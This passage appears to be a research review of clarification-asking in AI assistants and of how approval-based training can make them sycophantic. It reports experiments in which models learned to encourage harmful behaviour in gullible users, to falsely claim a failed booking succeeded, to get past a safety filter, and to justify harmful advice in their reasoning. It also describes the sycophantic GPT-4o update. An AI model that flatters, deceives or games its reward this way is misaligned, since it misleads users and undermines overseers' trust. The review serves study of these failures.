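| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

"Too much" covers redundant questions, which repeat an earlier question or ask for information the user has already given, and unnecessary questions, which the original request already answers. It also covers attempts in which three or more questions brought little improvement. The "too little" column excludes attempts with no questions, so it understates the problem for models that seldom ask.

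GPT-5.2's questions were wasteful on some tasks and valuable on others. On the tool tasks, it asked about twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet being able to ask raised both models' success rates by 32 percentage points. On code repair, GPT-5.2 solved 91% of tasks when it could ask, up from 69%, while Sonnet, which rarely asked, stayed at 79%. Pu and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

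The best available measure of over-asking is how often a model asks after a benign deletion. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of attempts when the missing detail was critical and in 58% when it was benign. When Pu and colleagues had it write an explicit plan before acting, those rates rose to 77% and 88%, so planning added many needless questions and hardly any useful ones. These rates are uncertain because only 15 office tasks had benign deletions, and the paper reports two different overall rates for GPT-5.2 on the office tasks, 87% in one table and 73% in another.

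### What an extra question adds

Pu and colleagues also changed what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user and measured the average share of each tool task that it completed. Each row covers 300 attempts.

| What the agent was told | Questions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing about the user's time | 186 | 23.3 points |
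| The user is working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| The user is waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

A gain of 16.7 points over 300 attempts is about 50 more completed tasks, so the 124 questions in the first row added about 0.40 of a task each. The next 62 added about 0.32 each, and the last 80 only about 0.09. If the burden of answering a question cancels out the benefit of a tenth of a completed task, the agent should stop after about 186 questions. The exact values are unreliable because they come from small differences between separate runs, but the benefit per question falls steeply.

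It also shows why gain per question, which Pu and colleagues use to compare models, is a poor way to judge how much an agent should ask. Their measure is as high for the busy user as for the standard instructions, because it doesn't count the tasks that the agent could have completed by asking a few more good questions.

These tests probably make asking look more useful than it normally is. Every task had something missing, and the instructions warned the agents that important information might be absent. In ordinary use, an agent also receives complete requests and gets no such warning.

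### When an answer comes too late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied how late in a task an answer is still useful. The researchers took 84 of the LHAW tasks, turned off the agent's tool for asking questions, and gave it the missing detail at a set point in its work. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 added for the tool tasks.

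Their starting point is that an answer loses value as the agent does more work based on a guess:

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

*V*(*t*) is the value of an answer at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing detail. If half of those actions do, the answer is worth at most half of what it was worth at the start, assuming the agent can't undo its work.

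The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when the missing detail was the goal or the source of the data.

| Detail arrives | Tools: goal | Tools: source | Code: goal | Code: source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| After 10% of the work | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
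| After 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was nearly as good as having it from the start. When the agent learned it after 30%, about three quarters of the benefit was gone. That drop is based on 18 combinations of task and model, five of which changed from success to failure. Information about the data source lost its value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can find some of it by looking around.

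The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that any kind of clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On code repair, agents that learned the goal or the source after 90% of the work still did better than agents that never learned it, possibly because code is easy to revise. On the tool tasks, late answers about data sources did coincide with slightly worse results than no answer.

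Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions on the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every session had a missing detail, so a rate of 52% doesn't show that GPT-5.2 asked too much, though the researchers call it an "over-clarifier". They also conclude that the models ask too late about goals, but on the office tasks the timing of an answer about the goal made no reliable difference, since the agents failed most of those tasks even with complete instructions.

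Their advice to check the goal within the first few actions still seems sensible, because an early question takes little time and could prevent a large loss. For other details, an agent can first spend a few steps looking for the answer, which would avoid some needless questions.

### How many questions people will answer

Simulated users don't get tired of questions, so evidence about patience has to come from people. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) describes 1,025 conversations between 53 people and a system that searched for products by asking about them. People answered 11.4 questions per product on average, and about 70% of them answered between 4 and 12. In a questionnaire, half said they were willing to answer 6 to 10.

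These people were probably more patient than ordinary shoppers. The researchers paid them, recruited only workers with a good record, and excluded anyone who read the product description too quickly or answered at random. The kind of question also matters. In the image-description study, where answers could be whole sentences, people gave fewer than five answers on average with either assistant.

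Researchers have tested clarifying questions on ordinary search engine users rather than recruited participants. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) measured how often users of a web search engine clicked an answer to a clarifying question shown with their results. Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" drew far more clicks than generic ones. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) also found specific questions more effective, and found that clarification helped most with short, ambiguous searches.

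Clicks are an imperfect measure of whether a clarifying question helped. In *MIMICS* (2020), a large collection of search data, people clicked more often on questions about longer searches, while human annotators gave the highest quality ratings to questions about single-word searches. An assistant trained to maximise replies could therefore learn to ask questions that people readily answer but that do little to improve the result.

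A needless question is also less of a burden in a search engine than in a conversation. As *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out, someone searching the web can ignore the question and go straight to the results, but someone using a voice assistant may not be able to. A chat assistant that sends only a question is closer to the voice assistant, because the user must reply to get an answer. If it includes a usable answer with the question, the user can skip the question.

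### What happens in real coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to share. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The paper reports that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished.

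Some of this pushback probably arose because the assistant didn't ask a question it should have. The most common type of user had a stable goal and kept correcting details, and a question might have revealed some of those details earlier. But a clarifying question would not have prevented an ordinary bug. Language models assigned the labels for pushback and user type. Developers who opt in to such a project may not be typical.

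Anthropic's own figures, published in February 2026, are more favourable. On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. The technology news site The Decoder also reports that Claude asked more often than users interrupted it on complex tasks. The sample was 500,000 sessions, according to a copy of the report's captions on MarketNews.

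Cosmic calls this a promising sign that agents can manage their own uncertainty. The comparison with interruptions is weak evidence for that, because people can also object after the agent finishes. In Baumann and colleagues' data, they did so about ten times as often as they interrupted. The two datasets aren't directly comparable, since the 16.4% applies only to the hardest goals, but counting only interruptions misses most complaints.

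Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* reports that when Claude stopped, it was to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to gather diagnostic information 21% of the time and to clarify a vague request only 13% of the time. When people interrupted Claude, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context, some of which Claude might have obtained by asking.

People also seem to prefer fewer checks as they gain experience. According to a summary of Anthropic's findings on the site of CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They apparently found it easier to watch for mistakes than to approve every action, although people who dislike working this way may have stopped using the product.

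Agents sometimes use questions to ask whether they can stop working. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a case study of agents speeding up performance-critical code, counted 35 structured questions from Claude Code to its user, 24 of which included an option to accept the current result or stop. The largest improvements came after the user questioned a limit the agent had claimed or directed it to another part of the system. None came after the user supplied missing information. This is a single project, but it shows that an agent that asks many questions isn't necessarily trying to find out what the user wants.

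### What developers tell their models to do

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, "and ask clarifying questions as appropriate". This guidance comes close to the value-of-information rule.

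The guidelines also allow the assistant to proceed on a stated assumption. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this guideline from the February 2025 version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." This leaves the model to judge when to ask, so two models could follow it and have very different error rates. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when it is uncertain, according to Darwin AI.

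### Making questions easier to answer

Training can reduce the number of questions an assistant asks, as it did for CLARITI, or penalise questions that take users a lot of effort to answer, as in PPP. An assistant can also reduce the burden on users by changing how it asks.

An assistant can ask questions one at a time or send several together. Pu and colleagues' judge counted combining questions as a fault, because the user may answer only some of them. Largely for this reason, it found fault with the quality of the questions in 97% of the GPT-5.2 attempts it reviewed. For a busy person, though, one message with four questions may be better than four interruptions. If each interruption takes *s* minutes and each answer takes *r*, sending *n* questions together takes *s* + *nr* minutes. Asking separately takes *m*(*s* + *r*), where *m* is the number of questions still needed after earlier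 answers have made others irrelevant.

Suppose an assistant has four possible questions but needs only two of them if it asks one at a time, and the user takes a minute to answer each. If every interruption adds five minutes, sending all four together takes the user 9 minutes, and asking two separately takes 12. In a live chat, where an interruption adds almost no time, the totals are about 4 minutes and 2 minutes. People in the image-description study received one question at a time, but the researchers didn't compare this with sending several together.

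An assistant can also offer choices, so that the user can click instead of writing. In a large test with real search engine users, once a question had more than two possible answers, adding more made little difference to how often people clicked. The test didn't compare the effort of choosing an answer with the effort of writing one. Choices can also leave out what the user wants, so the user should be able to give a different answer.

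Sometimes the clicks show that the question was unnecessary. When the search engine asked which version of Windows people wanted, "Windows 10" received over ten times as many clicks as the other versions. If that means all the others combined, an assistant that assumed Windows 10 would have been right for more than 90% of the people who clicked. It could show results for Windows 10 and mention the assumption instead of asking.

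A longer piece of work may involve several such assumptions, which the assistant can list at the top of a draft. The user then gets something useful immediately and needs to reply only if an assumption is wrong. OpenAI's guideline supports stating assumptions, but none of the user studies above compared such drafts with asking first, so it is unclear how often people would notice a wrong assumption or whether they would find a long list more tiring than a question.

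Finally, an assistant can remember earlier answers. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that helped ten simulated people around the house over several days. The robot recorded what it learned and decided each hour whether to ask or act. The versions that learned when to ask generally understood people's needs better than versions that never asked, and some of them asked fewer questions as their records became more useful. Because the people were simulated, this is weak evidence that memory would reduce the burden on real users. Preferences can also change, so an assistant that relies on an old answer without saying so may repeat a choice the user no longer wants.

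He and colleagues score the trade-off between accuracy and questions as

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

This penalises questions heavily. In the two-meetings example, guessing is right 70% of the time and scores 0.7. Asking every time is always right but scores only 0.5, so guessing scores higher no matter how easy the question is to answer or how much harm a wrong cancellation does.

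## How can this training teach an assistant to please instead of help?

In this section, "sycophancy" means only that an assistant tells its users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests, which misleads real people. The word can also refer to a simulated user accepting whatever the assistant tells it, which makes practice too easy. Such a simulated user is called "acquiescent" here.

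### From an easy user to a flattering assistant

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan that rests on a mistaken sales figure. In training, the assistant tries several replies to the same message. Some point out the mistake and others praise the plan. The simulated user doesn't notice the mistake, so it responds more warmly to the praise than to the criticism. If the reward includes the user's rating, the replies with praise score higher, and training makes them more likely. In later rounds, most of the replies contain some praise. If those with stronger praise get higher ratings, the assistant learns to praise even more strongly.

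The assistant learns to flatter only if the simulated user rates flattering replies higher than honest ones. Acquiescence alone doesn't cause this, because if the user gave every reply the same high rating, the ratings would cancel out when training compared the replies. Acquiescence can teach the assistant to guess, though. In the two-meetings example, a user who is equally happy whichever meeting the assistant cancels makes a clarifying question worthless, so the assistant learns not to ask. Simulators that rate conversations more generously than people do, or rarely push back, are therefore a warning sign, but they don't prove that an assistant trained with them will flatter.

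It also matters how much the rating counts. Suppose the reward is

$$R = a\,S + (1-a)\,A$$

where *S* is task success, *A* is the user's approval and *a* is the weight on success. Suppose flattery raises approval by 0.3 but lowers success by 0.5, because the user keeps the wrong figure. It changes the reward by 0.3(1 − *a*) − 0.5*a*, or 0.3 − 0.8*a*, so it pays whenever *a* is below 0.375. If *a* is 0.3, flattery adds 0.06 to the reward. If *a* is 0.5, it subtracts 0.1.

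More generally, if flattery gains *g* in approval and loses *l* in success, it raises the reward when *a* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). The loss counts only if the scoring program detects it, so when nobody checks the plan, or when the user asks for an opinion, *l* is zero and flattery raises the reward at any *a* below 1. The same reward can therefore be safe for code, where tests catch a bad result, and unsafe for advice.

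An assistant may also learn to flatter only some users. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and only 2% of users like flattery, while the rest lower their ratings by 0.3 when flattered. Flattering everyone lowers the average reward by about 0.35, but flattering only the 2% adds 0.06 in each of their conversations. An assistant that can recognise those users therefore earns more reward by flattering only them.

Most of the rewards described earlier depend on whether the assistant finishes a task, recovers a detail or asks a relevant question, not on approval. The closest to approval are CollabLLM's interactivity score and the helpfulness ratings in Suh and colleagues' experiment. An LLM judge assigns both, rather than the simulated user, but a judge may prefer agreeable replies too.

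### When approval was the whole reward

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested the extreme case, in which *a* is zero and approval is the entire reward. The starting model was Llama-3-8B, which had already had safety training and mostly behaved well. The same model usually played the user, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

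The researchers explain in a forum post with the same title that a language model rated each conversation from the user's point of view on a ten-point scale. The top sixteenth of conversations got a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs down. The researchers trained the assistant on these labels with a method similar to DPO that doesn't need pairs of replies, then repeated the process with the new version. They built four kinds of situation in which pleasing the user could conflict with helping.

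| Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to act on a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see this | To claim success, talk the user out of the trip or keep requesting details |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
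| A user's political question reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In the booking task, users tended to rate the assistant low when it admitted the error. None of the three alternatives got anyone a ticket, but each let the assistant avoid admitting the failure before the user rated it.

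Not every user in a therapy-style chat would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with two groups of users. The background descriptions implied that one group was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and that the other made its own decisions. Only the gullible group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

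Making the group smaller barely reduced the harm to its members. The researchers suspect that the number of such conversations matters more than their share of the total. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect many of these conversations even if the group were a tiny minority.

### Why the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding existing datasets that teach models to prefer safe replies. These did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

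They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the five versions they tried was reliably best. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which the filter usually missed.

In the therapy-style chats, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to produce them. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting nearly all of its conversations. The assistant had learned from borderline replies that passed the filter, in which slightly more encouraging messages got higher ratings than neutral ones. It then extended that pattern to replies much worse than any that training had rewarded. A filter that judges each conversation separately can't prevent this, because the conversations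 that pass can teach the pattern without any one of them being clearly harmful.

Standard tests often failed to reveal the change. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity barely moved in several experiments, and when only 2% of users were open to influence, the scores were no different from the original model's. The safety data improved some scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy-style chats. A test can miss flattery aimed only at certain people if it doesn't include anyone like them.

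Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers had a trained model reason in writing before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the prompt included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking a drug, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the doctors were wrong.

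Most of these 2024 experiments used a model that is small and old by current standards, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. The larger limitation is that nothing in the reward discouraged flattery. The results show that training on approval alone can produce manipulation, but not how much weight a mixed reward can safely give to approval. The feedback was also simulated, but Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same period in which training on real annotators' ratings led models to mislead those annotators about factual and coding answers.

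Later work supports their doubts about filtering. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy. One used preference training, such as DPO, and the other used ordinary training on examples. *FIGS* concludes that nobody has yet established a way to fix sycophancy during training.

### Approval from real users

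In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because it made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

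Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These were real users, and OpenAI mentions no simulated ones in its account. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The formula shows how this can happen even if success counts for as much as before. Suppose the reward is 0.5*S* + 0.5*A*, so flattery lowers it by 0.1. Now add a second approval signal with a weight of 0.5. The reward becomes 0.5*S* + 1.0*A*, and flattery raises it by 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. (These weights are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its own.)

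The case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Still, the case makes it hard to blame the problem only on unrealistic simulators. If people sometimes prefer agreeable replies, a more accurate simulated user will copy that preference.

It also shows that a test with real people can miss sycophancy. Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test tracked sycophancy specifically, and the company released it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

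The user studies of CollabLLM and of Suh and colleagues' assistants both relied on participants' own ratings or preferences, which flattery could make more favorable. The image-description study is less vulnerable, because praising the user's taste wouldn't have made the picture match the photograph more closely.

### Questions that please

A clarifying question can please the user without helping, even though admitting ignorance may seem like the opposite of flattery. One way to tell whether a question helps is to check whether any likely answer would change what the assistant should do.

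Almost everyone says yes to questions such as "Shall I go on?" and "Are you happy with this approach?", so the answers provide little information. But the questions sound considerate, and a judge that rewards interactivity may score them well. They can also shift responsibility for a decision to a user who is less able to make it. For example, a user who can't read code may approve a faulty program because the assistant asked politely.

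Leading questions are harder to recognise because they concern something the assistant needs to know. In the two-meetings example, the assistant could ask, "You mean the morning one, right?" Suppose everyone who means the morning meeting says yes, but so do half of those who mean the afternoon one, because they are in a hurry or trust the assistant. The assistant then cancels the right meeting 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of the time. That is 15 percentage points better than not asking, half the gain from a neutral question that everyone answers correctly. If a simulated user agreed with every suggestion, the leading question would bring no gain, although the conversation would look like a successful clarification.

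Most seriously, an assistant can ask a question to avoid contradicting the user. Suppose someone writes, "Antibiotics will clear up my flu, so how many days should I take them?" Asking how long the person has had symptoms would sound careful, but antibiotics don't work against the flu virus, whatever the answer. The assistant should say so, then ask about symptoms if it needs to know more. A question should come first only if the premise is unclear, for example if a doctor may have prescribed the antibiotics for a different infection.

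Similarly, in some conversations, the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained kept asking for information as if the booking had not failed. A program that only counted questions, or checked whether they were relevant to travel, could have scored this evasion as diligence.

### Clarify, correct or go along

If asking can be a way to avoid disagreement, training needs to make agreement with a false claim costly. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, trained models to choose openly between three actions: asking for clarification, countering the user's claim, and going along with the user. During practice, a simulated user often states a false belief, sometimes as an uncertain student and sometimes as a confident expert. The reward for a conversation is

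$$R = \eta\,c - \alpha\,n_q - \beta\,(1-z)\,n_d - \gamma\,z\,s$$

where *c* is 1 if the final answer is correct, *n<sub>q</sub>* is the number of clarifying questions and *n<sub>d</sub>* the number of times the assistant disagrees. *z* is 1 if the user is pushing a particular belief and 0 otherwise, and *s* measures how far the final answer endorses that belief. The other four symbols set the weight of a correct answer (η) and the costs of asking (α), of disagreeing for no reason (β) and of giving in (γ). The simulated user's approval doesn't appear anywhere.

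The researchers varied the penalties during training, so the same model can behave differently depending on the penalties it is given. In normal use, another component predicts suitable penalties from the user's message. To show how the penalties affect behavior, the researchers set them by hand and tested Llama-3-8B on requests with false premises, such as one that names the wrong author of a book. The table shows the model's first action.

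| Cost of asking | Cost of giving in | Asks | Counters | Goes along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6% | 10% | 84% |
| Low | Low | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| High | Low | 14% | 24% | 62% |
| Low | High | 19% | 68% | 13% |
| High | High | 16% | 84% | 4% |

(The last row adds up to 104%, so at least one figure in it is wrong.)

When the penalties for asking questions and for giving in were both low, the model usually asked a question instead of correcting the false premise. When only the penalty for questions was high, it mostly went along with the user. It usually corrected the premise only when the penalty for giving in was high. The table doesn't show how the conversations ended, so some of the questions may have led to a correction later. Under the formula, though, asking first gains nothing unless the user's reply improves the final answer. According to an appendix, training also explicitly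 rewarded questions on tasks with no correct answer, which may have encouraged the model to ask them here.

Ranaldi and Pucci measured how often models followed the user's hint, both before and after training. For Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 44% to 12% on multiple-choice questions, from 56% to 14% on maths problems and from 88% to 16% on false premises. The other two models they trained improved by similar amounts.

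The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper also reports that training corrected an average of 53.7% of Llama's sycophantic answers. A fall from 44% to 12% would require correcting at least 73% of them, and every other fall reported for this model would require at least 67%. Perhaps the paper defines sycophancy differently for the two measures. On the measure that gives 53.7%, DPO did nearly as well, at 47.1%, while just instructing the model to choose between the three actions corrected only 12.5%.

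The paper's results for questions of opinion suggest that a model that asks more often doesn't necessarily flatter less. An untrained model told to reason first asked for clarification in 31% of its first replies and still agreed with the user 87% of the time. The trained model asked in only 19% of first replies and agreed 55% of the time. The paper says that the trained model asked less often in its second reply, but its table shows an increase from 19% to 33%.

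### From missing details to false beliefs

Practice at asking about missing details may also help an assistant notice false claims. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, introduce AskBench, a test made from existing exam-style questions in maths, medicine, science and reasoning. In one half, 400 questions lack details that the assistant needs. In the other half, 400 questions are complete but contain confident false statements, such as a wrong account of how a drug works.

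Every question put to the assistant comes with a checklist of its missing details or false claims. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model plays the user and scores the assistant in training and testing. Before the last turn, a question or correction from the assistant scores 1 if it covers the whole checklist, 0.8 if it covers part and −0.8 if it covers nothing, while a final answer scores −2. On the last turn, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and another question −2. The score doesn't include the user's approval, and neither does Ranaldi and Pucci's formula.

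Zhao and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions with missing details and another on questions with false claims. The table shows how both copies did on the questions with false claims, in conversations of up to three turns.

| | Right answer | Corrected every false claim | Asked a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| Trained on missing details | 62.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
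| Trained on false claims | 54.8% | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 60.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 74.9% | 2.5% |

The second row is the most relevant because this model had practised only asking for missing details. It corrected all the false claims more than three times as often as it had before that practice. If practice at asking questions made assistants more deferential, one would expect it to correct them less often.

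But the training also taught the model to ask too many questions. The published reward penalises any answer before the last turn, even a correct one, which encourages the assistant to keep the conversation going. On a separate set of clear tasks, the untrained model always answered directly, while the model trained on missing details did so only 62.5% of the time. That set may contain as few as eight tasks, since all its percentages are multiples of 12.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training, corrected more of the false claims than the trained model, answered more accurately and rarely asked a needless question.

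The increase in right answers is also weaker evidence than it looks. On medical exam questions with nothing missing or false, the model's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6% after training on questions with missing details, and to 99.2% after training on questions with false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.3%. Such scores are surprising for a 7-billion-parameter model and might mean that the training data overlapped with the test. Better medical knowledge would also help the model notice false medical claims.

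In a stricter version of the test, the assistant gets only two turns and must use the first to ask or correct and the second to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected every false claim in 73.5% of cases but scored only 1% for accuracy, because it gave an answer in its first reply to 387 of the 400 questions. A person would usually prefer to get the correction and the answer together, so this version measures whether an assistant follows an unusual procedure, not whether it flatters.

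Neither version tests whether the assistant keeps its position when the user disputes it. In the paper's worked example, the assistant points out the error, the simulated user confirms the correction, and the assistant answers. A real user might instead insist that the original claim was right.

None of the other studies of clarification training described so far reports how often its assistant gave in to false beliefs before and after training. Ranaldi and Pucci report this, but they penalised giving in, so their result doesn't show what happens without that penalty. Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring this, but they measured corrections to a cooperative user, and their reward ignored approval. These studies therefore haven't measured whether training on simulated users can make a question-asking assistant more sycophantic. The experiments on approval alone and the GPT-4o update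 support parts of the proposed mechanism, but neither involved training an assistant to ask clarifying questions.

### Does the choice of simulator change measured sycophancy?

Pulipaka and colleagues tested sycophancy in longer conversations, where the user can keep pushing. They wrote 500 scenarios in advance, each with a character, a way of writing and a plan for applying pressure. In one, a user who is anxious about a performance review looks for ways to justify manipulating test data. Each conversation has five messages from a simulated user and five replies. In 390 of the scenarios, an LLM judge looks for unsupported agreement, praise or advice. The other 110 focus on whether the assistant ignores or distorts the user's feelings or overrides their choices, which the judge checks separately.

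The eight models they tested are recent, and all gave in fairly often. The share of conversations with a sycophantic reply ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. About two thirds of the failures were mild. The rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured those on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. In 94% of the failures, the sentence the judge picked as the clearest example came after the first reply, so tests that look at a single reply, or in which the user accepts the first correction, would miss most of these failures.

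The researchers then repeated 100 scenarios of each type with three different models playing the user. "Cold" means the assistant failed the check on feelings and choices. For those scenarios, the assistants had instructions to put accuracy first.

| Assistant | Failure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Gemma-4-26B as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sycophantic | 42% | 38% | 42% |
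| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophantic | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| GLM 5.3 | Sycophantic | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Cold | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cold | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | Cold | 10% | 12% | 31% |

The choice of simulator made little difference to measured sycophancy. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a small effect is possible, but the assistants ranked in the same order with all three simulators. The choice did affect measured coldness. GPT-6 Astra restated vulnerable feelings over several messages and raised the personal stakes, which exposed failures that the weaker simulators missed.

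Sycophancy rates may have been stable across the three simulators because they all followed the same plan for applying pressure. All three were also prompted language models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rates would be the same with real people or with a simulator fine-tuned on their messages.

A reward that penalises only agreement could make an assistant too cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its coldness rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Instructions that also asked for proportionate warmth resulted in a sycophancy rate of 24.9% and a coldness rate of 0.9%, though the researchers had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules. Ranaldi and Pucci penalised giving in but didn't measure coldness, so their models may also have become colder.

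These tests used finished assistants, and the choice of simulator could matter more in training. A finished assistant talks with each simulated user for five messages and doesn't learn from the conversation. During training, the assistant has thousands of conversations with the same simulator, so if that simulator gives higher ratings once the assistant gives in, the assistant has many chances to learn to give in.
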